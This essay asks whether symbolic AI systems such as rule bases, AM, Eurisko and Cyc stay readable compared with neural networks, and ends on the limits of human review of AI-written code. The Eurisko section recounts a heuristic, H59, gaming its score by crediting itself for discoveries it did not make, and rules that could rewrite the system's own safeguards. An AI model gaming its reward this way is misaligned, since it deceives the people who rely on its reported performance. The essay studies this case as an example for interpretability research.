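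In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on about 3,300 lines of code from the Linux operating system containing a flaw he already knew about. The model found the flaw in 8 runs and reported no flaw in 66, and most of the remaining reports were false alarms. When he gave it about 12,000 lines, it found the flaw in only 1 of 100 runs, but it also found a similar flaw that nobody had known about. Three months later, in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source software and 18 others that the organizers had not planted.

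Models have improved a great deal since then, so these success rates are out of date, but the two kinds of report still differ. An engineer can often confirm a reported flaw by making the program fail. She learns much less from a report of no flaws, because the model hasn't ruled out the inputs it didn't check. The same was true of the search for a losing plan in Siu and colleagues' experiment.

A model can be most useful when an exact checker determines the final answer. Suppose a model reads a parcel depot's rules and suggests checking whether a parcel could be both urgent and hazardous. A solver can settle that question for every parcel, and a poor suggestion wastes only a few seconds of computing time.

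The model must translate the question without changing its meaning. If the manager asks in English whether dangerous goods can fly, and the model translates "dangerous goods" as "lithium batteries", the solver will correctly answer a narrower question. Somebody still has to compare the formula with what she meant, and Greenman and colleagues found that trained people were weak at this.

### The same audits on a neural network

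Engineers can attempt versions of all five audits on a neural network, but most become weaker.

| Audit | On a neural network |
|---|---|
| Ask whether a statement follows | Run the network on an input and read the output; there are no stored statements from which anything could follow |
| Find the smallest responsible set | Estimate which inputs, internal units or training examples had the most influence |
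| Scan for contradictions and gaps | Try many inputs and look for inconsistent answers |
| Prove that the system never reaches a forbidden state | Possible for some networks, if someone can state the condition in terms of inputs and outputs |
| Remove a part and run again | Switch off some units and measure the change |

Removing one part of the system and comparing the outputs before and after is as easy with a network as with a rule base, and the result is just as exact. But an engineer who deletes a rule can state what it meant, such as "urgent parcels for islands go by air", so she knows what the comparison tests. A unit in a network is harder to describe because it may contribute a little to thousands of unrelated outputs.

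Some properties of neural networks can also be proved. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 internal units and took five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. The researchers didn't need to understand what the units did. The proofs were feasible because the networks were small and the inputs had clear meanings, which let the researchers write a condition like "if the other aircraft is far away and much slower" as a formula.

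Nobody can write down the condition "never overlook a battery" for a network that examines X-ray images of parcels, because nobody has defined what a battery looks like in pixels. The depot's rules can use the word "battery" only because a person or a scanner has already decided which parcels contain one.

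## Whether a symbolic system of general intelligence would stay readable

The audits of the depot depend on "battery" in the rules referring to the batteries in the parcels, which a scanner at the loading dock can ensure. But a symbolic system with general intelligence, able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, would also need symbols for things like sarcasm, a fair price and a suspicious noise in an engine. No scanner detects those, and some of the concepts the system needed might have no name in any language. People disagree about whether anyone could read the rules of such a system.

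### Names and what they stand for

John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that symbolic models seem readable mainly because of their labels. His example is a small causal model of a kind found in the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects how likely it is to rain and how often a sprinkler runs. Either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The argument has four steps:

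1. The calculation doesn't use the labels. The same mathematics could describe how the season affects someone's exercise and the temperature of her bedroom, how those affect her sleep, and how her sleep affects her work the next day.
2. Somebody could therefore replace every label with a random string, and the model would have the same content.
3. To interpret a model is to connect its internal parts to things in the world.
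4. Without the labels, finding out which part of a symbolic model stands for rain is basically the same problem as finding out what a neuron in a neural network responds to.

Wentworth adds that leaving the labels in place doesn't solve the problem. An engineer who sees a node called "tree" still has to check whether it reliably tracks trees, and he thinks this is no easier than checking a neuron. He suggests that people are lucky neural networks are ahead, because nobody can look at an unlabeled network and imagine they understand it.

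The depot's original five rules show what renaming takes away. With random names, they become:

1. If K7, then K2.
2. If K5, then K9.
3. If K1 is empty and K3 and K9 hold, set K1 to K6.
4. If K1 is empty and K2 and K9 hold, set K1 to K8.
5. If K1 is K8, do K4.

A stranger can still run these rules by hand. Given K7, K5 and K3, she can work out that the engine sets K1 to K6. An auditing program can still prove that K1 never receives a second value. Names can accidentally affect a solver's search, but otherwise the system behaves as before, and every prediction about its symbols still holds. But the stranger can't tell which questions matter. She doesn't know that K7 means a lithium battery and K6 means a plane, so she has no reason to worry about a parcel with both.

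The complaint about names is much older than Wentworth's post. Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who wrote about R1) published "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" in a newsletter for AI researchers in April 1976. According to Dr. Dobb's, one of the three mistakes it discusses is the use of "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes the code does. A passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023) describes a researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

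*Truly Part of You* quotes a similar test from McDermott. Some programs of the time stored the idea that happiness is a state of mind as a link between the symbols HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. If a programmer renames the second symbol G1073, the program stores only that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott thought "looks much more dubious".

McDermott was warning programmers against giving themselves too much credit, but a misleading name can also cause bad predictions. In the depot's rules, "hazardous" only makes a parcel eligible for the ship. A reader knows much more about hazards than that, such as that batteries can catch fire, and may assume that the system keeps hazardous parcels off planes. None of the five rules did that, and the urgent battery went by air.

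### Who connects a symbol to the world

One of several objections in the comments on Wentworth's post was that in a hand-built system, the engineers connect the symbols to the world themselves. For example, the value of "season" can come from a calendar and the value of "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve. Anyone who doubts a label can read how the program sets its value, which is rarely possible with a neuron.

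He replied that variables in ordinary programs often stop matching their names, and that many common bugs are of this kind. The depot would have such a bug if its scanner missed batteries wrapped in foil. He agreed that the problem is much worse when a machine generates the system, but he thought a machine-generated system was the fair comparison, since nobody can hand-write a model that does what deep learning does. Labels are informative when a person has chosen them and defined how the system assigns them, so the remaining disagreement is about how much of a generally intelligent system people could build that way.

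Another exchange was about a program that detects trees by looking for green pixels. One commenter called such a program interpretable, because anybody who reads it can predict that it will fail in a deciduous forest in winter. Wentworth replied that it is not interpretable as a tree detector, because that interpretation is wrong. If the aim is to predict the program, the commenter has the better argument. He can predict its behavior on a whole class of photographs by reading the rule and ignoring its name. But this works only because the rule is short and refers to green pixels, which need no further interpretation.

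Another objection was that symbolic systems come with a known method of inference. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running a standard algorithm for reasoning about probabilities, using an enormous model stored somewhere in its weights, they would consider this a great advance, even if the model remained unreadable. Someone who builds a symbolic system knows the method from the start. Wentworth said he partly accepted this objection.

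The objection is stronger than it may seem, because some audits rely far more on the engine than on the names. The program that traced the error about amputated fingers to six statements out of 379,704 would have found the same six if every term had been a random string. But a doctor would still have needed the real names to see that the conclusion was absurd.

Size alone doesn't make a model impossible to understand. A researcher in the discussion pointed to the game engine Unity, Pixar's image-rendering program RenderMan and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. No one person may completely understand these large explicit models, but he considered them far more interpretable than neural networks. They are good evidence that teams can keep big systems readable. However, their developers could draw on established theories of mechanics, optics and the spread of disease. Nobody has a comparable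 theory of how people recognize sarcasm, so a team trying to write one would have much less to start from.

### When a machine writes the rules

A later comment on Wentworth's post accepted its main point but called the title too strong. The commenter compared how many unlabeled parts a neural network and a symbolic model would need for the same task. If the network needs 5,000 and the symbolic model needs 5, the symbolic model is obviously easier to interpret. If the network needs a quadrillion and the symbolic model needs a trillion, the symbolic model is still a thousand times smaller, but nobody can interpret either. The commenter thought that symbolic models look readable today because they typically have a handful of parts that people chose, and that a symbolic model with general intelligence would have billions of unlabeled parts inferred from data.

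A system that can discuss any text has to store, in some form, what the texts are about, including tax law, knitting patterns and the plots of novels. Writing this content as rules doesn't reduce the amount of it. Researchers who hope for a readable alternative to neural networks therefore have to explain where such a system would store it all.

One answer is that a large system could stay partly readable if its content were well organized. A huge team of programmers might write a chatbot by hand, with a chess engine, an algebra package, a procedure for checking rhymes and a long list of facts. If somebody edited one of the facts, the chatbot's answers, poems and speculations would all change accordingly. No one could read the whole program, but an engineer could find the part she needed. Such a system is conceivable, but the example doesn't show how to build one in a reasonable time.

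Converting a finished neural network into rules wouldn't by itself make it easier to understand. In many networks, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once someone knows which units output zero for a given input, the remaining calculation is a single weighted sum. The network is therefore exactly equivalent to a decision tree. Each branch point tests, for one unit, whether a certain weighted sum of the inputs is above zero, and each endpoint gives a formula for the output. For a network with only 20 units, the tree can have up to about a million endpoints. Its rules are explicit, but a reader learns no more from a test such as "is 0.31 times the first input minus 1.7 times the second above zero?" than from the original weights.

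Researchers in program synthesis, who build software that writes programs to fit data, are more hopeful. A learned program can have an understandable structure even if its variable names are meaningless, as long as people chose the building blocks. For example, a 2015 system by Brenden Lake and colleagues learned to draw handwritten characters by composing pen strokes, so any program it produced described strokes. Language models can then suggest names for the variables.

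A skeptic in the same discussion accepted this for handwriting but doubted that it would hold for a model of the whole world, which might be a billion times more complicated. He asked how anyone would label the hunches of a great physicist. Automatic naming also brings back McDermott's problem. A language model may wrongly name a variable "risk of fire", and a plausible wrong name is probably worse for a reader than a meaningless one like K7.

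Hand-written rules have a mixed record. Programmers built strong chess programs with hand-written formulas for judging positions, and neural networks replaced those formulas only later. Computational linguists largely gave up trying to capture English in a formal grammar, because programs that learned from sentences parsed by hand did better. Chess has a small board and fixed rules, so the failure in linguistics is the more relevant precedent for general intelligence.

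### AM and the numbers its author named

In 1976, Douglas Lenat introduced AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics using a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. It began with concepts like lists and sets and arrived at prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) examines how AM got from lists to numbers and shows how much a name can add to a concept.

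AM had a test for whether two lists were equal. It loosened this test to produce one for whether two lists had the same length. It then used one of its heuristics to search for a way to rewrite lists so that any two of the same length would become equal. It did this by replacing every element with the letter T, so a list of three fruits and a list of three tools both became T, T, T. Lenat named the collection of all such lists "Numbers". AM went on to define addition and multiplication on them.

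Haase points out that Lenat, not the program, connected these lists to the idea of quantity. He anticipates the reply that this is only a philosophical complaint, and that reply is partly right. Joining T, T to T, T, T gives a list of five T's, just as 2 + 3 = 5. A mathematician who found the collection under the name G1073 could have worked out that it behaved like the whole numbers. In mathematics, a reader can check a name against the structure around it. Wentworth's argument applies better to symbols like "hazardous", which could mean almost anything that fits two rules.

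The name "Numbers" was still misleading about what AM would do next, because it suggests that the program could form a general idea of what many things have in common. Haase found that the heuristic could recognize only a handful of simple, fixed ways to group lists. It couldn't work on the kind of concept it had just produced, so AM never used the heuristic again.

Outsiders had trouble finding out what AM's rules were. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program as an example of AI research whose theoretical content is unclear, and called its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". In a response drafted in 1982, Lenat conceded some sloppiness. His thesis had presented about 243 separate rules in English, but in the program he had often combined several into one large piece of code, leaving about 150 rules, some of them very big. He also said that his critics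 had correctly worked out many of the unclear details for themselves, so the published rules were useful. But they were tidier than the rules the computer ran.

Lenat took years to work out why AM had succeeded. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) explains that AM made new concepts by altering small pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so altering the code for a useful mathematical concept often produced another useful one. When Lenat applied the same operations to heuristics, they almost always produced useless rules. He had written AM's rules and could read all of them, but he hadn't foreseen that they depended on the relationship between Lisp and mathematics. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a success for AI but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies to find out why it worked. Such studies might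 have found the answer sooner, and they would have included experiments on the running program as well as reading it.

### Eurisko's heuristics

Eurisko, AM's successor, could write new heuristics for itself. Lenat took care to make its statements precise. He noted that "the size of ships is large" could mean that every ship is large, that "large" is the usual answer when someone asks about a ship, that there are many ships, or that the program's records about ships take up a lot of memory. He listed six meanings, and Eurisko could represent each one separately. This removed an ambiguity that good names can't remove, but somebody had to decide what each statement meant when entering it.

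Eurisko designed a fleet that won a national tournament of the space war game Traveller in 1981, although nobody involved with the program had ever played the game. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again with a new fleet. According to Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, the organizers then told Lenat that they would cancel the competition if he entered again.

H59, one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, quickly earned a score close to the maximum of 999. Lenat recalls that he and his colleagues examined it with excitement but couldn't understand what was so good about it until they had monitored it carefully. Whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. The program raised the scores of rules that took part in discoveries, so H59 earned a high score without discovering anything.

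This is only one anecdote, and the researchers did find the cause. But they had designed the language H59 was written in and were looking at a single rule, which is much easier than reviewing a large knowledge base. They also had to consider the scoring system, since adding a name to a list is harmless in itself. Preventing such exploits was hard because Eurisko's rules could change any part of its code, including safeguards. Lenat eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the system couldn't modify it.

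Another new heuristic was that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and that Eurisko should delete them. This rule was very easy to understand. Eurisko happened to delete it among the first, which ended the problem. If the program had deleted the others first, it might have lost much of what it had learned.

A program can also adopt a sound rule for a bad reason. In the war game, ships with energy guns kept losing because opponents could buy enough armor to make themselves immune. Eurisko found that these guns can't hit anything at long range and produced the rule that a weapon with no chance of hitting at some range is probably not worth having in large numbers. Lenat thought this was a good heuristic, although range wasn't the main problem with energy guns. Someone who read the rule would get sensible advice but a mistaken idea of why the guns had failed.

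Eurisko also weakens the argument that symbolic systems come with a known method of inference. The program built its inference engine anew for each task, assembling a rule interpreter based on how much time was left, how many rules seemed relevant and whether the user appeared impatient. Its control procedure was also part of the knowledge base, so Eurisko could try to improve it. According to Lenat, the program's changes to its own control code always caused bugs. Designers can keep the engine fixed, and the theorems about self-modification don't rule out proofs about the updates they do allow. But they then give up whatever the system might have gained by rewriting its engine.

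Eurisko also changed its vocabulary. When it worked on circuit design, it stored the components of each device under the heading "Parts". As the lists grew to dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries, it replaced that heading with more specific ones, such as "Gates" and "DopedRegions". An engineer could follow this change easily because she already knew the words. But she would need a definition for another heading, "XorOutputTerminals", which was for sets of terminals of which exactly one can be an output. If a system invented thousands of such categories, she would have to learn a definition for each one.

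For decades, few people could have read Eurisko's rules. White_Flame reports in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that Lenat kept Eurisko's code to himself, that the papers on AM and Eurisko avoided technical implementation details, and that Lenat later said he had no copies. The code turned up in public archives after he died in August 2023.

### Cyc

Lenat's programs needed a person to enter new concepts and starting heuristics for every field they worked on. Alex_Altair and colleagues say this is why Lenat began Cyc, a database of millions of common-sense concepts and facts combined with an inference engine. Work began in 1984 and continued for the rest of his life. Cyc is the largest attempt to write down by hand what a generally intelligent system would need to know. It is also the fairest test of the reply that people can give symbols their meanings, because people chose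 its terms and wrote most of its statements.

Shortly before his death, Lenat made the case for this approach in a 2023 paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. They argued that even a long chain of reasoning in a system like Cyc can be trustworthy, because a person can inspect every step and trace each piece of knowledge to its source. They also wrote that general inference is far too slow in a logical language that can express anything people can say in English. Cyc gets around this with a large collection of faster, specialized methods. Lenat and Marcus didn't expect Cyc to be enough by itself, and they proposed combining its approach with language models.

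Their claim about tracing results is reasonable. Cyc's traces would let a person find the faulty assumption behind a bad answer, which is very hard to do with a language model. Predicting an answer is harder than tracing it, because the specialized methods that make Cyc fast enough to use can also make its answer depend on which method finds something first and how long the engine keeps trying.

A person also could not prepare by reading every statement. By the time she had read millions of them, she would have forgotten most, and the staff would have changed many others.

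Critics have mostly attacked Cyc on other grounds. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos considers it a failure because people would have to enter an endless number of facts, and Cyc couldn't learn enough of them by itself. Marcus and Ernest Davis also complained, in a 2015 article, that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could and couldn't do. Readable statements don't replace such an evaluation, and outsiders couldn't do one because Cyc was largely private.

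Cyc never reached general intelligence, so it can't show whether a hand-built system that did would still be readable. It does suggest that writing the rules by hand takes too long. Anyone who tries again will probably have a machine write most of the rules, and will then face the questions about names that Wentworth raised.

### More readable code than people can read

Programmers already have this problem with language models that write software. The output is ordinary code with sensible variable names and English comments, and a competent programmer can explain almost any line of it. But the models can produce it faster than people can review it.

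Suppose a company's AI agents write 20,000 lines of code a day. A careful reviewer who reads 300 lines an hour for six hours a day will get through 1,800, so the company would need 12 full-time reviewers to keep up. If the agents wrote ten times as much, it would need more than 100. Even then, each reviewer would know only her share of the code, and she might miss a problem caused by two changes that went to different people.

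A company that can't afford this may ask another model to summarize the code, but McDermott's warning about labels applies to summaries too. The computer ignores comments and would run the same program if every function had a random name. Suppose an agent writes a function called "remove expired accounts" that also removes accounts with no expiry date. The name is almost right, and so is a summary based on it. The reviewer would find the mistake if she read the condition inside the function, but if she has time for only 1,800 of the day's 20,000 lines, she will probably use the names to choose which ones to read.
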